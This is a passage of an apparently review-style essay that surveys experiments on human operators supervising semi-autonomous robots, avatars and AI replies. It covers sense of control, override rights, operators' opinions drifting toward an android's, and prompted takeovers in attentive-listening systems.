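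Participants' preferred robot depended on the risk. For watering plants or bringing in the mail, they mostly favoured the two robots that act by themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to drive the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer's autonomous robot last. They disagreed about the professional. One participant compared the arrangement to hiring a pet sitter, while others didn't want a stranger to see their packages and address. For someone who trusts the professional, the model's rating rises from 1.4 to 2.6, about the same as for the robot the owner has taught.

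All these ratings measure how much control the robot's owner felt. The professional in the survey is a remote operator, and no participant took that role. Driving the robot by hand would probably make the professional feel strongly in control, but owners felt least in control under that arrangement.

The operator's sense of control can conflict with the user's within a single task. Suppose a father has taught the robot to make his daughter a snack without nuts, and the operator takes over because the robot is slow. This takes control from the father and gives it to the operator. If the father had to approve everything the operator did, he would regain control, but the operator might feel overruled. A company that asked only its operators about their sense of control would not learn how much control the father felt he had.

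### Better than the person, worse than the machine

A right to override also affects the quality of decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these people could do much more than make small adjustments.

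People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 in *Hedges' g*, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by how much scores vary, with a correction for small samples.

| Experiments | People with AI compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
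| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The last two rows are the most useful for deciding who should be allowed to override the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with a study that used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and people with the AI 69 percent, so their corrections made the AI's answers worse. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a service-desk employee who knows the refund policy would improve the AI's answers, while a new employee might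 change a correct answer of thirty days to ninety.

It is harder to say which of the middle rows applies to an operator, who chooses between fixed options when clicking Approve or Reject but creates content when rewriting a reply. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the gain in those tasks was uncertain.

Later studies don't show a steady improvement in how well people do with AI, even though AI systems have improved and people have had more practice with them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to experiments from 2022 and 2023. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the numbers. In 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by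 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed the stricter comparison, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors by the agents may remain.

People and AI did better together in experiments that gave them different parts of the task. This is consistent with letting the operator decide the refund while the AI writes the reply, but those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no effect.

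Feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of better results in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. An operator who sends a reply and goes straight to the next draft does not learn whether the edit helped.

### Whether a small right of adjustment is enough

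Dietvorst and colleagues' findings suggest that people will accept and use a good system, feel satisfied and do little damage if their employer lets them change its output slightly. The researchers acknowledge that participants often made the model's forecasts worse, but argue that this may be acceptable if people make fewer errors overall.

A rough calculation with their figures shows how this can work. Suppose the model's average error is 18.2 percentiles and people's own is 24.5. If 47 percent of people choose the model unchanged and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is

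0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 = 21.5

If a right to adjust by up to 10 percentiles raises the share to 71 percent, and those people have an error of 17.9, it is

0.71 × 17.9 + 0.29 × 24.5 = 19.8

Nearly all of the gain comes from people who would otherwise have ignored the model. The benefit would disappear only if their adjustments raised the model's error to 20.3, which is about the error of people who adjusted freely.

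The calculation depends on people being able to refuse the model. If the employer could require everyone to use it unchanged, the average error would be 18.2 rather than 19.8. Contact centres often decide whether their operators work with an AI. Letting operators make small adjustments could still make their work more satisfying, or stop them from quietly rewriting every draft, but neither benefit follows from how many people choose a model in an experiment.

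A more serious objection, for anyone who relies on the operator to prevent harm, is that a small right to adjust may give operators a feeling of control without the power to prevent a bad outcome. If the operator could change the AI speaker's refund period by no more than ten days, the customer would hear "eighty days" instead of "ninety", and the answer would still be wrong by fifty days. This operator lacks the causal power that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* requires. If the firm then blames the operator for the false promise, the right to adjust has mainly shifted the blame.

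Dietvorst and colleagues can fairly say they deceived nobody, because their participants knew the limit and had to type a sentence describing it before they chose. Their method therefore differs from the useless settings in the hiring study and from illusory control, where the driver of a robot doesn't know that the robot steers itself. A person can reasonably prefer a little control to none, and the forecasts also improved.

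Giving people more power to intervene doesn't guarantee better oversight either. In Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), an online experiment with 292 people, participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. When they could monitor and adjust the recommendations, the share who preferred the algorithm rose by 7 percentage points. But the decisions became less accurate, and participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. Clinicians who accept faulty AI drafts have the same difficulty, and their mistakes can hurt someone. Sele and Chugunova add that the balance between uptake and accuracy probably depends on how reliable the system is, how expert the person is, and whether they can see and process the information behind the recommendation.

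The forecasting results therefore support letting people make small adjustments when the system is good, its errors are modest and people are free to ignore it. Choosing the greeting and tone of a correct reply is a similar case. An operator limited to those changes might use the AI more willingly and could do little harm. When the reply states a refund period, however, the operator is there to catch the occasional large mistake. To do that, they need to see the refund policy on the screen and be able to replace the answer or hold it back.

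## Experiments in which a machine speaks or gestures for the operator

A robot's reply usually reaches the customer soon after the operator clicks, whereas a forecast can wait on a screen. *Impact of Human Control Levels in Avatar-Based Verbal Interaction on System Usability* (Brito and Lopes, 2025) comes closest to testing how much control operators feel they have over such replies. Twenty-two adults played an employee at a fast-food counter or a shopping-mall information desk. A filmed customer ordered a burger or asked the way to the food court, and the participant answered through an on-screen character whose lips moved with the words.

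Under manual control, participants spoke for themselves, with on-screen prompts suggesting what to say. Otherwise they clicked a button to play a ready-made reply. They had either one button or three, and the character spoke at once or after ten seconds. Some participants heard the replies in their own recorded voice and the rest in a synthetic one. After each trial of about three minutes, participants filled in the Sense of Agency Scale. Scores run from 6 to 42 on its positive part and from 7 to 49 on its negative part, where a high score means feeling less in control.

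| Comparison | Positive part | Negative part |
|---|---|---|
| Three buttons or one | 28.0 or 23.5 (p = 0.013) | 23.5 or 27.0 (p = 0.003) |
| Own voice or synthetic | 26.5 or 25.0 (p = 0.006) | 25.0 or 25.5 (p = 0.70) |
| At once or after ten seconds | 26.5 or 24.5 (p = 0.089) | 24.5 or 25.8 (p = 0.29) |
| Manual control | 29.5 | Not reported |

People felt more in control with three buttons than with one. The single button gave them even less power than an operator has in approval mode, because they couldn't reject or edit the reply. None of the three factors significantly affected how easy people found the system to use.

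A ten-second delay had no significant effect, which is surprising because delays of less than a second weaken the sense of control in many experiments with buttons and tones. But the customer was on film and couldn't become impatient, and with only 22 participants the experiment could have missed a real effect.

Participants also answered five questions about the avatar on a seven-point scale. Hearing their own voice raised their sense that the speech was their own by 1.53 points, and having three buttons raised it by 0.90. Only the number of buttons affected how closely the avatar's actions seemed to match their intentions (by 0.82 points). Hearing their own voice may therefore make operators feel that a sentence is theirs without making it seem closer to what they intended.

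### How far to trust the result

This undergraduate thesis has several inconsistencies. The abstract mentions nine trials per person, while the procedure describes five. Five is probably right, because each person tried four button arrangements with one voice, plus manual control.

The statistics for voice are a bigger problem. They use *F*, which compares the variation an effect explains with the variation left over. With groups of equal size, F grows with the square of the difference between the averages. The 4.5-point difference between three buttons and one gave an F of 6.48, so the 1.5-point difference between the voices should give about

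6.48 × (1.5 ÷ 4.5)² = 0.72

Brito and Lopes report 8.07. Either the voice averages or the test must be wrong. Three of the five extra questions pass the same check. The thesis doesn't give the figures needed to check the other two.

The analysis also treats repeated answers from one person as if they came from different people. Twenty-two people each gave a rating in four button arrangements, and the reported tests are consistent with treating all 88 ratings as independent. But each person heard only one voice, so the voice comparison has only 22 independent cases. In the worst case, where a person's ratings differ only because of the arrangements, the correct F would be a quarter of the reported one. The effect of voice on the positive part would then no longer be significant (F = 2.0, p ≈ 0.17), but its effect on whether the speech felt like one's own would still be significant (F = 24.09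 ÷ 4 = 6.0, p ≈ 0.02).

The result for the buttons is more dependable because everyone tried both versions, and an analysis that ignores this is more likely to miss a real difference than to produce a false one.

Another inconsistency affects the comparison with manual control. Brito and Lopes give the positive-part score for the best button arrangement, which combined the person's own voice, an immediate reply and three buttons, as 30.0 in some places and 37.0 in others. If the effects in the table simply add up, this arrangement should score about 30, almost the same as the 29.5 for manual control. But the worst arrangement, with a synthetic voice, a delay and one button, scored 17.5, and Brito and Lopes describe the gap between best and worst as 19.5 points, which fits only 37.0.

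They conclude that a well-designed automated avatar can approach or even exceed the sense of control people have when speaking for themselves. It is reasonable to say "approach" if the score was 30.0, but "exceed" is only supported if the 37.0 figure is correct, and they report no test comparing the buttons with manual control. The manual arrangement was also a weak form of speaking for oneself, since participants followed prompts and the filmed customer couldn't respond to what they said.

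### From the click to the customer's answer

With a real customer, the operator's click makes the robot speak, and the robot's words may lead the customer to act. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied a similar chain in two experiments. A participant pressed a key, the computer spoke a command in a synthetic voice, and the command led to an outcome. In the first experiment, the participant gave either a general instruction with the space bar or a specific one with an arrow key. The second experiment was a game, to make the outcome matter more to participants.

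Didion and colleagues measured the immediate feeling of agency with intentional binding, and in the second experiment they also asked people whether they had caused the outcome. People felt agency over the computer's spoken command but not over the final outcome. They still judged that they had caused the outcome if their instruction was specific and the outcome was meaningful.

An operator who clicks "offer an exchange" might likewise accept that they caused the customer to take one, even if it didn't feel that way at the time, while one who clicks only "reply" would have less reason to. The absence of binding is weak evidence about agency, given the dispute over what binding measures, but the judgements are relevant to any employer who expects operators to take responsibility. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers prompt people to reflect on what their instructions led to, because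 designers can't rely on people immediately feeling that they caused it. A contact centre could do this by showing operators how some of the conversations they approved ended.

### Gestures the operator didn't make

An operator who speaks through a robot also has to move it, and doing both at once is tiring. In *Investigation of Usability and Sense of Agency with Manual/Automatic Cybernetic Avatar Operation*, Jianwattanapaisarn, Utsumi and Miyashita tried to relieve operators of part of this work. Nineteen people played a company receptionist, talking with a filmed guest while using a joystick to make a small tabletop robot nod, bow or raise its hand. They repeated each scene five times. After the first time, the software began making gestures automatically, based on that person's earlier ones.

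In one version, four buttons each produced a different gesture. In the other, a single button started a gesture that the software chose. As automatic gestures increased from one repetition to the next, operators' sense of control fell in both versions. Usability ratings rose significantly only in the four-button version.

The fall may have happened because the robot didn't respond to the joystick during automatic gestures. Somebody who pressed "bow" during an automatic nod, for example, got no bow. In the four-button version, people whose presses were ignored more often scored lower on the positive part of the scale (r = −0.35) and higher on the negative part (r = 0.25). Jianwattanapaisarn and colleagues suggest letting operators interrupt automatic gestures, which seems sensible, but they didn't test it.

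Their design also can't separate the effect of automation from that of repetition, because nobody repeated the scenes without automatic gestures. Practice could explain the better usability ratings, and boredom with the same filmed guest could explain part of the loss of control. As in Brito and Lopes's thesis, the statistical tests treat repeated answers from the same people as independent.

Automatic movement doesn't always weaken the operator's sense of control. In *Effect of Agency to Teleoperated Communication Robot by Semi-autonomous Nod* (Nakamichi and Nishio, 2016), people listened to a speaker through an android that combined their nods with automatic ones. They then watched recordings taken from the speaker's side and rated how far the movements were their own. When the automatic nods came at suitable moments, participants kept their sense of agency over the android's movements.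 They also judged the automatic nods more appropriate to the conversation than their own.

People probably find it easy to believe that a well-timed nod was their own, because listeners often nod without deciding to. But the ratings were based on a recording, and people who see well-timed nods on video may assume they made them. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence of what people felt while they were listening.

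### Leading the operator's eyes

A related experiment used the fact that people also move their eyes without meaning to. Each student talked with two people through a robot whose head followed the student's gaze. An eye tracker measured where the student was looking on a live video, and a green circle marked the spot. At certain moments the software took over and turned the robot towards whoever had started to speak, or briefly towards a listener who had made a sound of agreement, and moved the green circle to the same place. The researchers hoped that the student's eyes would follow the circle and that the student would believe they had moved the robot themselves.

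When a listener made a sound of agreement, students looked at that person about 30 percent of the time without guidance and over 70 percent with it. Twelve students compared having full control over the robot's head with having none, and felt less in control when the robot always moved by itself. Twelve others compared full control with shared control, in which the software took over about 20 times, for 1.5 seconds each, during a three-minute conversation. Their sense of control did not fall significantly when control was shared.

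The researchers had told this second group that the robot would sometimes move by itself, but half of them didn't notice when it did. The other half noticed only once or twice, always when the robot glanced at a listener who was responding to somebody else. Several students thought this glance was unnatural. Three who noticed the automatic movements rated their control lower than when they moved the robot themselves.

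The researchers conclude that the guidance maintained the sense of control by making the student's movements harder to distinguish from the robot's. That may be right, but in the mixture the students also had real control about five sixths of the time. They might have felt just as much in control if the robot had turned by itself for 30 seconds without moving the green circle. With twelve people, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate loss of control.

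People may feel some agency over a movement just because they can predict it. In Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues' *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (2019), two people shared control of one virtual body. They estimated their actual control well, but overestimated their sense of agency when they could anticipate how the body would move. A nod at the end of a speaker's sentence is easier to anticipate than a bow in the middle of one.

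Students operating the robot found listening more comfortable when its gaze was fully automated. They also tended to remember more of what the other person said, although that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.067). Partial automation brought neither benefit. If the operator's task is to catch a wrong promise, it may be better to automate the robot's head openly and completely so that the operator can concentrate on what is said. The operator would feel less in control of the head, but that matters little at a service desk.

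### Operators who come to agree with the robot

An operator who moves part of a robot may also start to share the opinions it expresses. Kubota, Ogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Alignment of the attitude of teleoperators with that of a semi-autonomous android*, asked 45 people, mostly students, to rank ten paintings by Claude Monet. Each then watched on a monitor as ERICA, a lifelike female android, recommended the painting they had ranked sixth to a man in another room. The man, an experimenter following a script, showed little interest at first but eventually agreed to buy a postcard of the painting.

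All participants held down a button whenever the android spoke, for about three minutes in total. The button made the android smile for 15 participants, made her hand open and close slightly for another 15, and only marked on a recording when she was speaking for the remaining 15. The android made the same movements in all three groups, because the software supplied whichever ones the participant didn't control. Participants then answered unrelated questions about art for 15 minutes and ranked the paintings again.

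| What the button did | Average change in the painting's rank | Felt that they were operating the android (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Made the android smile | Up 1.33 places | 8.07 |
| Moved the android's hand | Up 1.53 places | 7.53 |
| Marked when she spoke | Down 0.07 places | Not asked |

Both groups that moved part of the android changed their ranking significantly more than the group that only watched. The movement itself hardly seemed to matter, since a slight hand movement added nothing to the recommendation. Kubota and colleagues offer *self-perception theory* as an explanation, which holds that people partly work out what they think by observing what they do. Someone who helps an android praise a painting may conclude that they like it too.

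The groups were also told different things. Participants who moved the android were told that they were cooperating with her and that their movements could make her behaviour more natural, while those in the third group were told that they were collecting data for future development. Feeling that they were on the android's side could have changed participants' rankings even if the buttons had done nothing.

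Either explanation is a concern for supervision, because an operator protects customers only if they are ready to disagree with the AI speaker. People in this experiment didn't choose any of the words in the recommendation, yet they felt strongly that they were operating the android, and their opinions moved towards the one it expressed. If the same happens at work, operators who feel closely involved may check what the AI says less independently than colleagues who only read the transcript.

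A preference for a painting is easier to change than knowledge of a rule. An operator with the refund policy open on the screen can still see that it allows thirty days, not ninety. The risk is probably greater when the operator has nothing to look up. An operator who smiles and nods through an AI interviewer might come to share its assessment of an applicant, and approve a rejection that another person would have questioned. Researchers could test this by giving the same faulty assessments to operators who smile and nod through the AI and operators who don't, then counting how many each group approves.

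Kubota and colleagues suggest that employers may have to warn operators about this influence and obtain their consent. They also think it could benefit operators, who may feel less upset by a rude customer if the robot responds cheerfully. Consent is even more important if a firm uses the effect this way, because the firm would be deliberately shaping its employees' feelings through the machine they supervise.

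### Menus, live sound and virtual reality

The equipment also determines what operators can hear and how quickly they can respond. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026) compared three ways for a hidden operator to control a robotic head. Five operators each talked with five users, once per interface, for 75 conversations in all. They discussed ethical dilemmas, such as whether robots should act as judges.

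With the *restricted menu*, the operator saw the user on video, read an automatic transcript of their speech and clicked on prepared replies. The researchers had generated most of the text of these replies with ChatGPT and then revised it. The *menu with live sound* had the same replies, but the operator could also hear the user. In *virtual reality*, the operator wore a headset, saw the user through a camera on the robot's head and spoke freely, while the robot copied the operator's facial expressions.

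| | Restricted menu | Menu with live sound | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's workload | 3.18 | 3.09 | 4.04 |
| Usability for the operator (0 to 100) | 38 | 62 | 43 |
| Silence before the robot answered | 6.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Chance that the robot interrupted the user when the speaker changed | 18% | 14% | 6% |
| User's sense of social presence | 2.47 | 3.10 | 3.56 |

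Letting the operator hear the user shortened the silence by four seconds, even though the operator still used the same buttons. Letting the operator speak freely as well saved less than another half second, which was not a significant difference. Operators who had to rely on the transcript complained that it contained errors and that they couldn't time their replies. Two felt rude because they kept interrupting.

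This suggests that the operator of a semi-autonomous avatar should listen to the conversation, not just read it. Listening limits fan-out, because a person can skim several transcripts in turn but can't follow five voices at once.

Users preferred virtual reality on nearly every measure, perhaps partly because it was the only interface with a human voice. In that condition, 42% of users suspected that a person was controlling the robot, and about half of them mentioned the voice.

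One operator enjoyed the greater freedom in virtual reality, and another felt "a higher degree of responsibility". But operators had to remember the arguments without a menu, and they had to build rapport by themselves when a user was withdrawn or defensive. One found the restricted menu "easier socially", because they could withdraw from awkward moments.

Miniota and colleagues asked about workload and usability but not the sense of control, so the operators' comments about responsibility are the closest evidence on it. The study had five operators, too few for a statistical comparison. All five had experience in performing, such as theatre or stand-up comedy, and only an hour's practice with the equipment. Contact centre employees might find it harder to improvise but would know their subject better.

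A second robot could take over some of the talking so that the operator doesn't have to choose every reply from a menu. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* proposes *shared agency* for its pair of robots. The operator can ask the second robot for support, but the robot decides what to say and when. The designers expect this to keep the operator's mental workload acceptable. In Didion and colleagues' experiments, however, people judged themselves to be the cause of an outcome when their instruction was specific, and a request for support is general. The operator may therefore not feel responsible for what the second robot tells the customer, even if they welcome its help.

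### Replies written by a language model

Unlike a language model's replies, the prepared replies in these experiments don't depend on what the customer has just said. The closest comparisons with live generation involve written text. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), participants replied to emails without AI, by writing a prompt for the AI, or by answering AI-generated questions. Answering questions gave people a significantly weaker sense of agency and of control than either other method. The differences were large but, judging by the statistics, only 12 people took part.

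At the service desk, an operator writing a prompt might type "no refund after thirty days, offer an exchange". With the question method, the AI would ask the operator whether the customer can have a refund and then write the answer. The operator makes the same decision either way, but with the question method the AI chooses what to ask. If it asks only whether the reply should sound friendly or formal, the reply is sent without the operator checking the refund period. But a good question could improve the operator's actual control. "Did she buy it within the last thirty days?" would direct attention to the fact that determines the refund, even if the operator felt that the AI was leading the conversation.

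People may feel more strongly that a text is their own when they put more effort into it. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared ordinary ChatGPT with versions that made people do more themselves, and with writing without ChatGPT. Participants felt more ownership with every higher-effort version than with ordinary ChatGPT, and they felt the most when writing without it. When asked what ownership meant to them, 17 participants mentioned how much of the work they had done and 14 mentioned whether the ideas were theirs.

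Writing alone was not the condition that took the most effort, so adding steps to an AI tool could make using it more work than writing without one. A contact centre that made its operators retype part of every draft might give them a stronger sense of ownership but lose the time the AI was supposed to save. A sense of ownership also doesn't show that an operator has checked the text, since someone could retype "ninety days" and feel that the sentence was theirs without checking whether the figure was right.

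*Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes ProxyMe, a prototype for studying the same question in speech, but has no results from users yet. A person in virtual reality answers a question aloud. The system transcribes the answer, a language model rewrites it, and the person's avatar speaks the new version in a copy of their voice or a neutral synthetic one. The person doesn't approve the wording first, and they watch their avatar from outside as it speaks.

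The process takes about 11.6 seconds, including 7.5 seconds to produce the voice. This is slightly longer than the delay in Brito and Lopes's experiment, but here the person is talking with a virtual character who responds. Zhang and colleagues are looking for ways to speed up the process, and expect a long delay would make the avatar feel like a separate machine.

In a planned experiment, participants will discuss moral dilemmas, and an avatar will repeat what they said, improve it or argue for the opposite conclusion. It will speak in either a clone of the participant's voice or a robotic voice. After each conversation, participants will rate their sense of agency and authorship. The reversed argument is the most informative condition for supervision, because participants know what they meant and can hear that the avatar has said something else. If they claim the opposite conclusion as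 their own more readily when they hear it in a copy of their voice, firms should be wary of having an AI speak in the cloned voice of the operator who has to catch its mistakes.

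## Experiments on when the operator should take over

In the experiments with reply buttons and automatic gestures, the researchers decided beforehand what the operator and the machine would each do. A takeover changes that division during a conversation. Ishiguro and colleagues write that operators should control their avatars directly "only when necessary", which leaves open who or what decides when that is. Researchers have tried three answers to this question.

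| Arrangement | Who notices the trouble | Who decides when the operator joins |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Operator | Operator |
| Prompted takeover | System | System proposes, operator clicks |
| Assigned takeover | System | System |

The operator chooses the words in all three. At the service desk, an operator who is free to choose when to take over can catch the promise of ninety days if they are listening and know the refund policy. If the operator can take over only when the system signals, the software has to detect that something is wrong.

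### One operator for three users

In 2021, Kawahara and colleagues built a prototype that assigns the operator to users. Its task is attentive listening, in which the user does most of the talking and the system gives short replies to encourage them. Three users talked simultaneously to separate copies of the system, and a picture showed each user whether the machine or the operator was listening. During the first minute, the operator listened to each user in turn. After that, the software chose once a minute which user needed the operator by checking three signs in a fixed order.

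| Order | Sign of trouble | How the software detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silence | The user has said nothing for ten seconds |
| 2 | Poor replies | A language model classes more than half of the system's replies in that minute as inappropriate |
| 3 | Low engagement | A second model classes the user as not engaged, partly from how many names and other meaningful words they use and how many generic replies they receive |

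The operator's screen showed a notice ten seconds before a switch, with the reason for it. The screen also showed a transcript of each conversation, with the names of people and places highlighted to help the operator catch up. In the session that Kawahara and colleagues illustrate, the software moved the operator to a user who had fallen silent. It then flagged its own replies to another user as poor and moved the operator there, leaving the first user with the software again.

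Earlier semi-autonomous robots, including one in a train station, mostly relied on the operator to notice trouble or on a fixed phrase such as "That is not right". Automatic checks can detect more problems, but these made many mistakes. The model for judging replies was right 68.4 percent of the time, and the model for judging engagement was right 70.0 percent of the time.

As a rough calculation, suppose a user receives five good replies in a minute, and the model misjudges each one with a probability of 31.6 percent, independently of the others. There is then an 18 percent chance that it flags at least three of the five, which is enough to call the operator. With three users who are all doing fine, this check produces at least one false alarm in 46 percent of minutes. If the engagement model also misjudges 30 percent of engaged users, the two checks together produce at least one false alarm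 in 81 percent of minutes. The real error rates may differ for good and bad replies, but many of the operator's visits would probably go to people who didn't need one. A needless visit does little harm to the user being visited, but it keeps the operator away from the other two.

The timetable also weakens the silence check. Kawahara and colleagues say the operator should take over immediately when a user falls silent, but a user who falls silent just after one decision could wait most of a minute for the next.

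Kawahara and colleagues tested the prototype with 18 students, half of whom talked to a version without an operator. The students with an operator gave higher ratings for understanding, smoothness and satisfaction. However, these nine students took part in groups of three, so there were only three supervised sessions, and the paper reports no statistical test. The trial shows that a person can move between three conversations on the software's instructions, but it can't show that the software chose good moments, because there was no comparison with operators who moved between users by their own judgement or at random.

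### Operators who never stepped in

Operators who are free to choose when to take over may not do so, even when a conversation is failing. Kawai, Lala and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the prototype for three users, found this in pilot experiments for *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*. They had assumed that people are good at sensing when a conversation is going badly. Operators listened to a user talking with a screen character and were told to take over if the user seemed disengaged or the conversation was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences. Users rated this system no better than one without an operator.

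Kawai and colleagues suggest three reasons: the situation was new and the operators had no time to get used to it, social norms discouraged them from interrupting, and some may not have been able to tell when to step in. Practice would help with the first and explicit permission with the second, but only some way of detecting when to step in would help with the third.

The second reason has no real equivalent in the navigation and cockpit tasks that theories of automation come from. A pilot can switch off the autopilot without being rude to anyone, but an operator who breaks into a conversation has to start talking to a stranger in the middle of a story, without being sure of doing better than the machine. One of the performers who operated a robotic head for Miniota and colleagues liked being able to withdraw from awkward moments, and an operator with free choice can avoid such moments by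 never clicking.

### Four triggers

Kawai and colleagues then added prompts. Their AI speaker had four kinds of reply and used the first one on the list that it could produce: an expression of feeling ("That's great!"), a question about a detail, a repetition of a key word, or a formula such as "I see". It fell back on formulas when the speech recogniser was unsure of what the user had said. A prompt appeared on the operator's screen when any of these conditions was met:

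- The user has been silent for more than four seconds.
- Two turns in a row by the user are shorter than 20 characters, counted as speech sounds.
- The last three replies from the AI were formulas.
- None of the last four replies from the AI expressed a feeling or asked about a detail.

An invented conversation can set off all four. A student tells the character that she and her sister hired a boat on Sunday, and it answers "I see". She says that it began to rain when they were halfway across the lake, and it answers "OK". She says that they rowed back and watched a film at home, and it answers "Yes". This is the third formulaic reply in a row, so the first prompt appears. An operator who clicks now could ask how wet they got, but a friend would have asked that a turn earlier.

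Suppose the operator doesn't click. The student explains who chose the film, and the character repeats "A film". Four replies have now passed without a feeling or a question, which meets the last condition on the list. She takes two short turns, "A comedy" and "It was fine", and then stops talking. After four seconds, the silence condition is met too. The operator then has about one second to react, because the AI speaker suggests a topic when a silence lasts more than five seconds.

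Two of the conditions concern the user's behaviour and two concern the AI's replies. Kawai and colleagues preferred simple rules to a machine-learning model because they wanted the operator to see exactly why a prompt had appeared. They tested thresholds on recordings of earlier sessions and chose ones that would produce a prompt in most sessions but still leave most of the talking to the AI. They acknowledge that recordings can't show whether an intervention would have helped.

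The rules would work badly at the service desk. A customer who answers the robot's questions with "Yes" and "Five weeks ago" has given two short turns, though the conversation is going well. When the robot promises her ninety days, no prompt appears because she is pleased and talkative.

### What the prompts achieved

In the main experiment, 60 university students each talked for eight minutes about a topic of their choice. Twenty talked to an operator who spoke through the character throughout, twenty to the AI alone, and twenty to the AI with prompted takeovers. In this last group, the operator was told to take over only when a prompt appeared, say something short, and hand control back to the AI.

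Students rated the character highest on all five measures when the operator did all the talking. Compared with the AI alone, having the operator take over when prompted significantly raised ratings for empathy and interest, but not for naturalness, satisfaction or timing. The benefit seems to have come mainly from fewer very low ratings. Students who got on well with the AI rated it about as highly without an operator as with one.

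The operator took over a median of 4.5 times per session (range 0 to 14) and spoke for about three seconds each time. Total speaking time averaged 18.5 seconds, or 4 percent of the session. Counting only this speaking time, one operator could serve about 26 users (eight minutes divided by 18.5 seconds), but this leaves out the silence around each takeover and all the time the operator spent listening for a suitable moment.

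It is surprising that so little speech changed the ratings. One explanation is that a few well-chosen words rescued failing conversations. Of the 16 students who experienced a takeover, 12 agreed that takeovers improved the conversation, and 10 agreed that the timing was appropriate. Another explanation is that the researchers had told these students that a person would be listening and could join in, whereas students in the AI-only group had no listener to think about. The empathy ratings included statements such as "The agent was listening intently", which is easier to agree with if somebody is listening. A fourth group, with an operator who listened but never spoke, would separate the two explanations.

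Kawai and colleagues also compared the number of takeovers with the ratings and found weak negative correlations, the strongest being −0.32 for enjoyment. They label these values R², but a square can't be negative, so they must be ordinary correlations. They conclude that the frequency of takeovers has little influence on how users see the character. With 20 students, however, the true correlation for enjoyment could plausibly be anywhere from −0.67 to +0.14. Prompts also appeared more often in conversations that were going badly, so a negative correlation could arise even if every takeover helped.

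### Should the system choose the moment?

Kawai and colleagues infer from the pilots and the main experiment that operators shouldn't choose freely when to take over, and that letting the system decide "seems to be somewhat justified". The evidence is weaker than it looks because free choice and prompting were never compared in the same experiment. The pilots used several people who were new to the task, whereas a single operator who knew the aim of the research handled all 20 sessions of the main experiment. That operator might have done just as well without prompts.

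The main experiment also added prompts and banned takeovers without them at the same time. The results may support the prompts, but they give no reason for the ban. Suppose the student mentions that her sister has been ill since the boat trip, and the AI says "That's a shame" and asks which boat they hired. Both replies count as excellent under the rules, so an operator who finds them insensitive gets no prompt and can't take over.

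A better test would assign trained operators to one of four conditions: no prompts, prompts they could follow or ignore, prompts marking the only times they could take over, and prompts at random times. If random prompts worked as well as triggered ones, operators would have needed permission to interrupt more than they needed help deciding when to do it.

Neither Kawai and colleagues nor Kawahara and colleagues measured the operator's sense of control. Berberian and colleagues found that people felt less in control when a computer chose the action, which suggests that operators would lose some sense of control if software chose when they took over. But the pilot operators who never clicked were completely free to choose when to take over, and they caused nothing to happen. An operator who speaks for three seconds when the system signals, and then hears the user start talking again, may well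 feel more in control than they did.

### Takeovers from a language model

Both of these systems built their replies from templates, so the ratings describe an outdated kind of AI speaker. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* reports that researchers from the same group ran an attentive listening android at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, using the language model GPT-4.1 to generate its questions and expressions of sympathy. A language model can nearly always ask something specific, so triggers that count formulaic replies would rarely fire. Its mistakes are more often fluent but wrong replies, which these triggers don't detect.

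The best evidence on people taking over from a language model comes from Alibaba, where Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of takeover. The algorithm called a worker either because the problem was beyond the AI's abilities (a technical reason) or because the customer had expressed frustration or dissatisfaction (an emotional one). Workers could also take over on their own judgement.

Takeovers for technical reasons preserved service quality, while those for emotional reasons preserved it much less well. After emotional takeovers, workers sent fewer messages, wrote a smaller share of the conversation, and asked for information and offered solutions less actively. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, they often did so before the customer's mood had become hard to change, and they kept up their effort better.

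Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention is essential. That is plausible, and it is a problem for any trigger that waits for the user to show displeasure, because by then the damage has begun. But the experiment randomly assigned workers, not takeovers, so workers may have picked chats they thought they could save, while the algorithm may have sent them customers who would have been hard to please at any point.

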